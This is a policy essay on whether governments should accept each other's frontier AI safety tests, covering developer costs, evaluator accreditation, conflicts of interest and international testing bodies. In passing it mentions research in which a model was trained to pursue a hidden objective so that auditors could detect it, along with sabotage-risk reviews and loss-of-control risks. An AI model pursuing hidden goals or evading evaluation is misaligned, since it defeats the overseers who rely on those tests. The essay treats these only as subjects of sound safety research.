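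A US executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for cyber tests, which the White House finalised in August. Developers can give the government up to 30 days of access before trusted commercial partners receive a model, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

According to Lehane, California began with disclosure rules, New York took a similar approach and Illinois added outside verification. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that in September 2026 Newsom also signed two bills that establish a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. An auditor who verifies a company's disclosures may not need to test the model.

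More laws may follow. Australia is planning one, and members of Congress had proposed several federal frameworks by September 2026, though Congress had not enacted any. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls one of these proposals, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override state AI laws so broadly.

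No government in the table requires every frontier model to undergo government tests before release. The compulsory work is mostly developers' own evaluations and disclosures, and outside checks on both.

### What an outside test costs a developer

When a government builds a test, as the UK did with Zero Energy, it pays for much of the work and mainly needs access to the model. The developer's costs are harder for outsiders to see, and reciprocal acceptance would reduce some more than others.

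The most obvious cost is staff time. Engineers have to set up access, and somebody has to explain the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's framework would let evaluators ask relevant questions and entitle them to reasonable answers. Five evaluators would probably ask many of the same questions, so acceptance could save a good deal of staff time, although foreign regulators would have questions about a report they hadn't produced.

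Secure access also takes work each time an institute tests a model. An institute that wants a model without its safeguards has to protect it from theft, and Anthropic wants the protection to match the damage a theft could do. OpenAI's blueprint would give the American centre access to classified computers. An institute that accepted another's results wouldn't need the model, so the developer would have one fewer installation to arrange and check.

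The cost of designing the test varies most. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that evaluations differ considerably in the resources they need and the strength of the evidence they provide. A company can rerun automatically graded questions cheaply, but the bill may be large if a law makes it hire biologists to build and supervise a new test. Government testers can also save a developer money, because they have knowledge that it lacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outside help is particularly valuable on highly specialised or classified subjects, where developers may not have the necessary data or expertise.

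Delay matters to companies whose competitors release new models every few months, and its length depends largely on scheduling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five governments each need 30 days to test a model. The developer waits 150 days if they test one after another, but only 30 if they all test at once. Now suppose the other four accept 70% of the first government's test, wait for its report, and then all spend the same nine days testing the rest. The developer waits 39 days, so acceptance saves work but delays the release by nine days compared with simultaneous testing.

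Some delays have causes other than repeated testing. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An agreement to accept foreign test results wouldn't have helped, because the order restricted who could use the models. OpenAI's proposed deadline for evaluations addresses delay more directly than reciprocal acceptance would.

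Repeated testing also raises the risk of exposing secrets. If each of five evaluators independently had a 1% chance of leaking something important (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 5%. Acceptance would reduce the number of people who handle the model, but more people would see the sensitive parts of the report, since foreign governments would be relying on it. Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators to disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, so an evaluator bound by it would need an exception to show a foreign regulator everything behind its conclusions.

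### How much acceptance could save

The developers' argument depends on how many governments want a test (*k*) and how many staff-weeks each test takes the developer (*C*). Without reciprocal acceptance, the developer spends *kC* staff-weeks on testing.

With acceptance, the developer goes through one full test. Each of the other *k* − 1 governments accepts the part of its own test that the first one already covered. This share is the overlap, *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. Each government then tests the remaining 1 − *s* itself. The developer also spends *a* staff-weeks per government on filing the first result. The total is

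*C* + (*k* − 1)(1 − *s*)*C* + (*k* − 1)*a*

Subtracting this from *kC* gives a saving of (*k* − 1)(*sC* − *a*). Acceptance therefore saves work only if the overlapping work, *sC*, is greater than the work of filing, *a*.

Take five governments, 20 staff-weeks per test and one week per filing. Separate testing costs 100 weeks. If the tests overlap by 70%, the first one takes 20 weeks, the remaining parts of the other four take 6 weeks each, and the filings add 4, for a total of 48. If they overlap by only 20%, the remaining parts take 16 weeks each and the total is 88. All the numbers in this table are invented, and each test costs 20 staff-weeks throughout:

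| Governments | Overlap | Weeks per filing | Separate tests | With acceptance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 1 | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| 2 | 70% | 1 | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| 5 | 20% | 10 | 100 | 124 | −24 |

The third row may be closer to the present, when few governments test frontier models before release. The last row shows that acceptance can cost more than it saves if regulators want many extra documents for a test that covers little of what they need. Harmonization helps by increasing the overlap, and a common report format would reduce the cost of filing.

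The formula leaves out some savings because it assumes that every later government uses only the first result. If the third government could also accept the second's results, the total would fall further, especially where the overlap with the first test was small. The formula also treats all staff-weeks as equal, though a company may have only a few people who can safely give outsiders access to a model without safeguards.

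Even the best case in the table would save a large developer little money. Fifty-two staff-weeks is one person working for a year. If each test took 200 staff-weeks instead of 20, the saving at 70% overlap would still be only about 11 people working for a year. Anthropic's framework would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such companies could afford either amount, even several times over if they released several models a year. Developers have stronger arguments about delay, security and scarce specialists.

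The thresholds also weaken the argument about start-ups. Lehane worries especially about small companies' resources, but OpenAI wants compulsory evaluation to target only the most capable models, which few small companies build. Badly drafted laws could still burden them with paperwork, but that is again a problem with the laws.

### Whether the burden is real

OpenAI and Anthropic give no figure in their main policy papers for the time or money they have spent on repeated tests. For chemicals, the OECD has estimated how much mutual acceptance of test data saves. Amodei writes that if a company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter very little may take up 95% of its compliance efforts. He draws on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, but the 95% figure looks like an illustration, and it concerns badly chosen requirements rather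 than repeated ones.

In November 2024, the American and British institutes published results for the same model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes their work as "separate but complementary tests" of biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities. That description doesn't show how much the tests overlapped, but it suggests that two institutes can avoid some duplication by talking to each other, without either having to accept the other's results.

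Developers also take both institutes' tests voluntarily. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic says it already submits its systems to the American centre and UK AISI before deployment, and it asks for sustained investment in evaluators. If it thought the second test was a waste of time, it could decline, as the reports from September suggested it might. Presumably it gets something in return, such as expert advice or more credibility with customers. The burden can't be prohibitive, at least with only two institutes.

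A company can also benefit from describing a safeguard as a burden. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies which let the federal government review their models voluntarily should receive protection from liability and from state rules on frontier security. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Lehane as saying that part of the incentive should be "that you don’t have to go through the state stuff". Developers would have received an exemption from binding laws in exchange for a voluntary review. This is a reason to check whether the test that remains under any acceptance proposal is at least as demanding as the ones it replaces.

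OpenAI's newer blueprint would make the federal test compulsory, which answers part of this criticism. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) worries that Congress could override state laws quickly while the American centre would need years to build up its capacity, which might leave both levels of government without working rules for a time. It adds that evaluators have no agreed methods for several of the risks in the blueprint, including loss of control, and that OpenAI would have the centre develop them later with the companies it evaluates. A promise to accept a single federal test in place of state rules would be premature if nobody had yet designed the test.

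Developers can reply that they are no longer simply trying to avoid regulation. OpenAI backed four California bills in September 2026, saying it had reconsidered its position on some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. Anthropic opposes overriding US state laws unless Congress enacts a federal regime at least as strong as its own proposals. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, which a company that only wanted easier tests would be unlikely to propose.

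They can also argue that a second test by a weaker institute adds little safety. Lehane wants the best testers to evaluate the most capable models, partly so that hospitals, power companies and other defenders can get the tools before attackers do. His argument is reasonable for US states, few of which could test for classified risks. It is less convincing for the UK, which has more testing experience than most governments.

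The developers' best reply is probably that the burden of testing could grow. Anthropic observed in 2024 that regulations tend to accumulate and are hard to remove once passed. Developers may be able to tolerate two voluntary tests but might not be able to tolerate ten compulsory ones, and by then each government would have its own staff, methods and legal deadlines to defend. This is a good reason to agree on compatible methods and report formats now, but a weaker reason for governments to promise to accept results from institutes that have not yet demonstrated their competence.

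The companies could make their case much stronger by publishing how many staff-weeks each outside evaluation took, how long it delayed a release and which parts repeated earlier work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked with the American and British institutes, so they should already be able to compile most of this information.

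## The case for accrediting evaluators across borders

OpenAI and Anthropic both want large developers to hire outside evaluators, but a regulator in another country cannot easily tell whether a particular evaluator is competent. Accreditation, in which an authorised body formally confirms that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do specified tests, could help. States would agree on how to judge competence and then accept reports from any evaluator that qualified, whether or not a government ran it. Brazil could use a report from a private evaluator in Canada without having its own institute, as long as it trusted the body that accredited the evaluator.

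Governments already rely on cross-border accreditation for many ordinary products. UKAS, the British accreditation body, calls the principle "accredited once, accepted everywhere". For frontier AI, accreditation could add private testers to the small number of government ones. But it depends on a long chain of checks, several of which have no good equivalent yet for frontier models.

### How a paint laboratory earns acceptance abroad

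Suppose a toy maker in Singapore wants to show British customers that its paint contains very little lead, and sends samples to a local laboratory. The laboratory works to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. The standard requires it to employ qualified staff, keep its instruments calibrated, use methods it has shown to work, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, and deal with threats to its impartiality, such as pressure from a customer.

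The laboratory applies to the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) for a defined scope, which lists the particular tests it wants to offer. Accreditation for measuring lead in paint by a named method, for example, would not cover testing whether the toys catch fire. SAC sends assessors to the site, including someone who knows the technique, to read the records, interview staff and watch them work.

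SAC also looks at the laboratory's results in proficiency tests. In these tests, an organiser sends portions of the same paint to many laboratories without telling them how much lead it contains, then compares each answer with a reference value. After granting accreditation, SAC continues to monitor the laboratory. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, requires a new assessment at least every two years and a full reassessment within five. SAC can suspend or withdraw the accreditation if the laboratory's work gets worse.

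A British customer is unlikely to know whether SAC does its job well, so accreditation bodies check each other. In a peer evaluation, a team from other countries' bodies examines SAC against ISO/IEC 17011 and watches its assessors at work in a laboratory. A body that passes can sign a recognition arrangement, in which each signatory treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. UKAS can then tell British customers that the Singapore laboratory is as competent as one UKAS accredited.

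Until recently, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran a similar one for certification bodies, which mostly audit companies' management systems or certify products. APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC* reports that a single organisation took over both bodies' work on 1 January 2026. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* states that the new organisation's single recognition arrangement covers the scopes of both predecessors. SAC has joined as a full member, and its existing accreditations remain valid.

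Regional groups, such as APAC for Asia and the Pacific, do much of the peer evaluation. *International recognition*, by IAAC, the group for the Americas, explains that a regional group needs recognition from the global organisation before its members' accreditations can count internationally.

The arrangement binds accreditation bodies, not governments, so a British regulator can refuse the Singapore report unless a law or trade agreement requires it to accept the report. Since 2010, EU law has required national authorities to accept certificates from each other's accreditation bodies, provided those bodies have passed peer evaluation. States that wanted reciprocal acceptance of frontier evaluations would need to make a similar commitment in addition to accrediting evaluators.

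The existing system has one political advantage over the Network of AI institutes, which is that its members include China's national accreditation body, while China is outside the Network. A Chinese evaluator could in principle qualify through the same kind of peer-reviewed process as a British one, at least for tests that don't involve secrets.

### Scoring a comparison test

Organisers often score comparison tests with a number called E:

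E = (lab result − reference result) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

U is the expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard error, so the range from U below the result to U above it should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The laboratory passes if E is between −1 and 1, meaning its result differs from the reference by no more than their combined uncertainty.

Suppose a laboratory and a reference tester each measure how often a model breaks into the same simulated network in 100 attempts. The laboratory records 45 successes and the reference tester records 30. For a success rate *p* over *n* attempts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Doubling it gives a U of about 9.9 percentage points for the laboratory and 9.2 for the reference. E is therefore 15 / √(9.9² + 9.2²), or about 1.1, so the laboratory fails.

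Even if a laboratory and the reference tester were equally good, chance alone would produce a fail in about one in 20 comparisons, so a fail doesn't prove that the laboratory did anything wrong. An accreditation body would normally want an explanation before taking action.

The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts and on what counts as uncertainty. All the numbers in this table are invented:

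| Laboratory | Reference | Extra uncertainty for the laboratory's set-up | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 | None | 1.11 | Fail |
| 45 of 100 | 300 of 1,000 | None | 1.45 | Fail |
| 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | None | 0.98 | Pass |
| 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 10 percentage points | 0.89 | Pass |

With few attempts, laboratories can report very different results and still pass the test. The UK institute reported 3 successes in 10 attempts for Claude Mythos Preview, and another laboratory could have reported 7 in 10 and passed, although the two results would give governments quite different impressions of the model. The calculation also fails for a model that succeeds every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero, and so is the estimated uncertainty. Statisticians have better methods for such cases, but laboratories would have to agree on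 one.

In the last row, the laboratory claims a further 10 points of uncertainty because its set-up might have affected the score. This is reasonable. OpenAI points out that the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work, can change important aspects of the model's performance. But nobody has agreed how large the allowance should be, and a large enough one would let almost every laboratory pass.

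Using E for dangerous capabilities has a more basic problem. A paint laboratory that finds more lead than a sample contains has made a mistake, but an evaluator that gets more successes out of a model than the reference tester may be better at bringing out what the model can do, and a worried government would want to hire that evaluator. Organisers could get around this by fixing the prompts, tools and budget for the comparison and separately testing how well each evaluator brings out a model's full abilities. In the second test, only a low score would count against an evaluator.

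### What a frontier evaluator could show an assessor

Most of the steps in laboratory accreditation have a rough counterpart in frontier evaluation:

| Step | Paint laboratory | Frontier evaluator in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence standard | ISO/IEC 17025 and established methods for measuring lead | The same standard could apply, but few methods are settled |
| Scope | Lead in paint, by a named method | Practical for automated question sets, much harder for agent tests |
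| Site visit | Assessors watch a technician | Assessors could watch a run and read the logs, if they had permission to see them |
| Comparison test | Portions of the same paint | No agreed reference model |
| Surveillance | New assessment at least every two years | Probably needs to be more frequent, as methods change within months |
| Peer evaluation | Other countries' accreditation bodies | The same bodies, which would need to find experts on frontier models |

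The competence standard is a smaller obstacle than the methods. The July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would give an assessor several things to check, such as whether evaluators compare automatic scores with human judgements on a sample of answers, record every change they make to a prompt, and consider whether the model might have seen the questions in training. But the guidance is written for evaluators who use existing tests. It leaves out agent tests, attempts to get around safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. If accreditation bodies accepted only methods that the Network had agreed on, they would exclude most of the tests that governments care about.

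Accreditation bodies sometimes grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory modify its methods or develop new ones within a field where it has proved its competence. An evaluator with a flexible scope for cyber tests of AI agents could build a new cyber range without reapplying. It would still have to show the assessors how it had checked that the new range measured what it was supposed to. This would be difficult because evaluators disagree about how much their tests show. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluations, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons as testing moves from single models to systems of several agents.

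A system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today, as fathomai points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, so even a competent evaluator's report can go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), finds that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. An acceptance agreement would therefore have to tie each report to a specific model version and set of safeguards. It would also need a rule for when an update is large enough to require a new test.

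Reference models might be easier to supply than reference paint, because a model with published weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can go to every laboratory as an exact copy. But such models may be less capable than the ones governments most want to test, and laboratories could look up earlier results. A better reference might be a model with a planted flaw that only the organiser knew about. In a similar test in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. This kind of test would show whether an evaluator can find a problem that is known to be there, although it wouldn't measure how precisely the evaluator scores cyber skills.

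Security clearance is probably the hardest problem to solve. Some tests for biological or nuclear risks use classified information, and each government decides for itself who may see it. Accreditation by the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) wouldn't entitle a Singapore company to see British secrets, and SAC's own assessors might not be able to watch the test. Allied states could recognise each other's clearances for this purpose, but that would shrink the group of participating countries and make the system much less open. Otherwise, accredited private evaluators would do the unclassified tests and government institutes would keep doing the classified ones.

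Accreditation also doesn't give an evaluator access to a developer's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluators so far have worked without access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge those developers' internal safeguards. Even an excellent evaluator that can test only the public version of a model can't report much about the version the company's staff use.

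### Standards and registers in progress

Nobody yet runs an accreditation system for frontier evaluators that several states accept, but some organisations are working on parts of one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes grading audits by the level of assurance they provide. It says that frontier auditing in the full sense does not exist yet, but counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at its lowest level, AAL-1. Such grades could help with reciprocal acceptance, because a state could commit to accepting reports at or above a certain level instead of treating all accredited reports alike. The paper also finds that current assessments mostly cover what models can do and how they tend to behave, and pay little attention to how companies manage risks. Capability tests resemble laboratory work, while reviews of a company's management are closer to what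 certification bodies do, so frontier evaluators may need more than one kind of accreditation.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. METR's May 2026 report on frontier risks came with a completed checklist. An accreditation body could assess evaluators against AEF-1, but at present evaluators fill in the checklist themselves.

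In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British government favoured professional certification or registration of individual assessors as a first step, with a code of ethics and a skills framework to prepare for it. This seems sensible while the methods are unsettled, since an assessor's skills stay useful longer than any one test. But a foreign government couldn't tell from an assessor's certification whether the assessor's employer could protect a model from theft or resist pressure from a client.

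California has gone further in law, with two AI audit bills that Governor Newsom signed in September. Under one of them, AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with a state agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so many capability tests would fall outside the definition. Auditors must describe their procedures to the agency and give the basis for any claims about their accuracy. They must also tell the companies they audit what they couldn't assess and where they lacked access. The other bill, SB 813, covers how third-party verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive.

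Registration in California will fall short of accreditation. The agency will publish what auditors submit and can remove those who break the rules, but the law does not require it to check their competence before registering them. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and every entry will carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. A Japanese regulator could use the register to find out which auditors exist and what accreditations they hold, but could not treat registration as evidence that an auditor is good at testing models.

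One of the 22 indicators in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is meant to measure how ready countries are for this kind of recognition. It covers mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, and includes whether a country has signed the IAF and ILAC recognition arrangements. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed have relatively stable arrangements in these areas.

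That count isn't very informative about AI, because a country can qualify if its accreditation body is good at assessing laboratories that test concrete. Most countries in the sample have had signatories for years, so the low overall figure probably reflects the other items in the indicator, such as joint investigations across borders. More than 40% of the countries have stable arrangements for independent verification, but that indicator includes accreditation for auditors of companies' management systems, who don't need to test a model. The World Internet Conference recommends starting with joint evaluations and exchanges of methods, and only gradually exploring the mutual recognition of results.

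### Evaluators who depend on developers

Manufacturers usually pay the laboratories that test their products, and accreditation manages the resulting conflict of interest but does not remove it. The conflict is harder to manage in frontier evaluation because there are few developers, and an evaluator that upsets one could lose much of its income or its access to the most capable models. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small organisations that depend on the companies they assess. Some also employ people who hold shares in an AI company or might later want a job there.

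AEF-1 bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these rules leave large gaps. The checklist's question about simultaneous employment covers evaluation staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who have just left the company or hope to join it. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures about an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to that question.

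He also objects that the standard doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Goodfire, one of the four organisations that will work inside OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still let Goodfire do the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a small stake may not affect its judgement. Still, a foreign regulator would want to know about the investment before deciding how much weight to give the findings.

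In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised the close ties between the Forum's members, the AI industry and charities in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI risk. Charitable money makes evaluators less dependent on developers, but a donor can also own shares in an AI company. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose such holdings.

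Some of these gaps look easy to close. Scientific journals commonly ask authors about competing interests from the past few years, and *PNAS* goes back 48 months. A similar rule would place little burden on evaluators, because it would only require disclosure. Excluding everyone with a recent tie would be harder in a field where much of the expertise comes from developers.

California's law takes a middle course. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not assess their own work. Reasonable payment for the audit is not by itself a conflict of interest. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Legislators dropped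 that ban, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later still has a reason to be lenient.

Rules about jobs and shares don't address an evaluator's need to be invited back. Koivula and Tlaie propose dealing with this through a pooled fund for independent assessments, so that assessors wouldn't depend directly on the companies they assess. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also relies on a fund. If a company disputed a finding, a skilled panel that took no part in the original evaluation would consider the technical questions. A protected reserve within the fund would pay for the panel's work, so the company couldn't put financial pressure on the people judging its complaint.

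The same design may make it difficult to share results across borders. Only the company and the oversight body that designates evaluators would receive the full report, while everybody else would get a public statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. An acceptance agreement would therefore have to give other states' regulators the full report as well.

### A competent test can still miss the danger

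Critics can object that accreditation only certifies that an evaluator follows proper procedure. An evaluator might correctly follow its protocol and report its uncertainty, yet still miss a danger because the protocol measured the wrong thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings of a test. Accreditation would make such results look more authoritative without making them more relevant to the real world. In other industries, certified products have sometimes turned out to be dangerous.

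Supporters can fairly reply that, for ordinary laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025 requires more than good paperwork. A laboratory must show that its methods suit their purpose, and comparison tests check its results as well as its procedures. Governments will also use evaluations even if nobody accredits the evaluators, and they are better off knowing that the people who ran the tests were competent. A poor protocol can mislead a government whether or not the evaluator is accredited, but an unaccredited evaluator may also make basic mistakes.

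Checking laboratories against a reference result works less well for frontier models. Chemists can measure the lead in a reference paint in several independent ways, so a laboratory that agrees with the reference is probably right about the paint. Evaluators have no comparable way to measure a model's true ability to attack companies. The reference result would come from another evaluator running much the same test, and if that test were misleading, every laboratory could match the reference and still be wrong. Planted flaws would help, because the organiser would know the right answer, but only for the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant.

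Accreditation seems most useful where the question is narrow and the method is mature. A certificate could show that an evaluator ran 100 attempts on a stated model version with a stated budget and counted the successes correctly. States could reasonably accept each other's evidence on those points and still judge the danger for themselves.

### What companies do with the findings

A correct finding improves safety only if somebody acts on it. Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for evidence of such action in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own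 published frameworks, and 179 of those met stricter criteria for significant risk.

The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. A response counted only if the company had documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

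The true share of neglected findings is probably lower than 86%, because a developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Outsiders can't tell how much lower. The study also didn't compare accredited evaluators with others, so it doesn't show whether accreditation would change anything. Companies might take findings from accredited evaluators more seriously, but they might also go on as before, because accreditation by itself doesn't oblige them to respond.

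Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. These procedures would matter even more under reciprocal acceptance. A government that evaluated a model itself would have its own reasons to press the developer about what it found. If five governments instead accepted one accredited report, each might assume that another was following it up. An agreement would therefore have to name the authority that asks the developer for an answer and checks the repair.

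## The case for one shared international testing body

A Brazilian regulator that relies on an accredited evaluator in Canada has to trust the evaluator, the body that accredited it and the foreign teams that examined that body. States could shorten this chain by jointly owning a testing body. It would have one secure site and one expert staff, and all its owners could use the results. This would technically replace reciprocal acceptance, since no state would be accepting another state's test, but one test would still count in many countries.

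### What the owners would gain

The best argument for a pooled facility is that states could trust its findings more than they trust one another's. When Japan uses a British evaluation today, it relies on engineers hired by the British government and sees only what that government chooses to share. At a pooled facility, Japanese engineers could help write the protocol, watch the runs and read the logs. Japan would still depend on the facility's managers, but it would have a say in appointing them. Joint testing could help most between rivals. China would probably not act on an American institute's finding that a Chinese model was dangerous, but it might act on one that its own engineers had helped produce.

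The members would also build each test only once. Britain spent five months on Zero Energy and has good reason not to lend it, whereas a shared facility's ranges would belong to all the members. A developer would negotiate access once. One authority would be responsible for following up each finding with the developer, so five governments couldn't each leave that to the others. And a country like Sierra Leone could afford a small share in a facility long before it could afford its own institute.

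### A consortium of developers and evaluators

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the earliest detailed proposal. It describes an organisation that would pool the expertise of its members, AI developers and third-party evaluators, and would not be owned by states. The consortium would coordinate evaluations and develop standards from them. The results would help to manage developers' responsible scaling policies, which are their own promises about the safeguards they will add as models become more capable. They would also support a coordinated response if a test revealed something dangerous.

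The paper blames poor coordination for many of the problems with testing in 2023. It lists only six third-party evaluators, including Apollo Research and the RAND Corporation, though it doesn't claim the list is complete. Those working with the leading developers seemed to look only for extreme risks and to neglect other widespread harms, such as disruption of the financial system. A central body could notice such gaps and direct evaluators to them.

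A shared consortium could also simplify communication. With five developers, six evaluators and ten governments (invented numbers), 140 pairs from different groups might need to share information. If they all dealt with the consortium instead, there would be 21 channels.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues would consult the people affected, do more research and hold workshops before writing a final proposal and looking for funding. Having developers as members would probably make access to models easier to arrange, but it would also make the results harder for a foreign regulator to accept, because the regulator would want to know, for example, how much say OpenAI had in choosing the tests for its own models.

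### From national institutes to an agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that cooperation among the national institutes grow into an International AI Agency. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The institutes would run their first frontier evaluations and build up the Network, and governments would use the AI summits to agree on safeguards. The agency would then start to monitor whether states complied, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres.

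The agency would also promote research and share access to AI, which would give countries without an AI developer a reason to join. Belfield proposes a stronger incentive, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier models.

This agency would mostly supervise national regulators, much like the organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed for certifying jurisdictions. Companies would share their safety tests with their own government, and national institutes or other independent testers would later run more tests. The testers would need structured access (controlled use of a model without a copy of it) or perhaps the model's weights. If the agency also ran a testing site, it could check the national institutes' work directly.

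The nuclear comparison works fairly well for the supply chain. According to Belfield, each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few governments could therefore decide who gets the hardware. He acknowledges that his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made huge data centres unnecessary.

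The comparison with the IAEA works less well for testing. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but AI evaluators have no agreed unit of danger. Models, unlike uranium, can also be copied, so a stolen one can be in twenty countries within a day. The IAEA also leaves reactor licensing to national regulators, so even under the usual template for a powerful AI agency, each state decides whether a plant may operate.

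*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty requiring rigorous oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its governance. An international network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. States would share authority, but each could keep its own laboratory.

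Some of the proposed treaties in the review would move AI development into a shared laboratory. Bilge's would do so for models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation), and Miotti and Wasil's would do so from 10²⁴. Belfield estimates that the 2023 model GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, which is 200 times the lower limit and 20 times the higher one. Today's frontier models are presumably well above both. These treaties would require the United States to give up its companies' most valuable work, which is much more than lending a model for a month of tests.

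Scientists from China and Western countries have jointly proposed a milder arrangement. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, calls for developers to show their own authorities that a system won't cross agreed red lines. An international body could eventually set standards and verify that states enforce them, and countries could make market access depend on compliance. Most testing would again take place within each country.

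### An American body that would test foreign models

The proposal that got the most attention in 2026 came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of the AI developer Google DeepMind. On 14 July he called for a US standards body that would test frontier models before release. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that the industry funds FINRA, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

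In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the testing body's board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He doesn't mention seats for other governments. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire world-class staff and pay for large-scale computing. It would write the tests itself and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on those that concern national security.

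Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The body would define a frontier model by its scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

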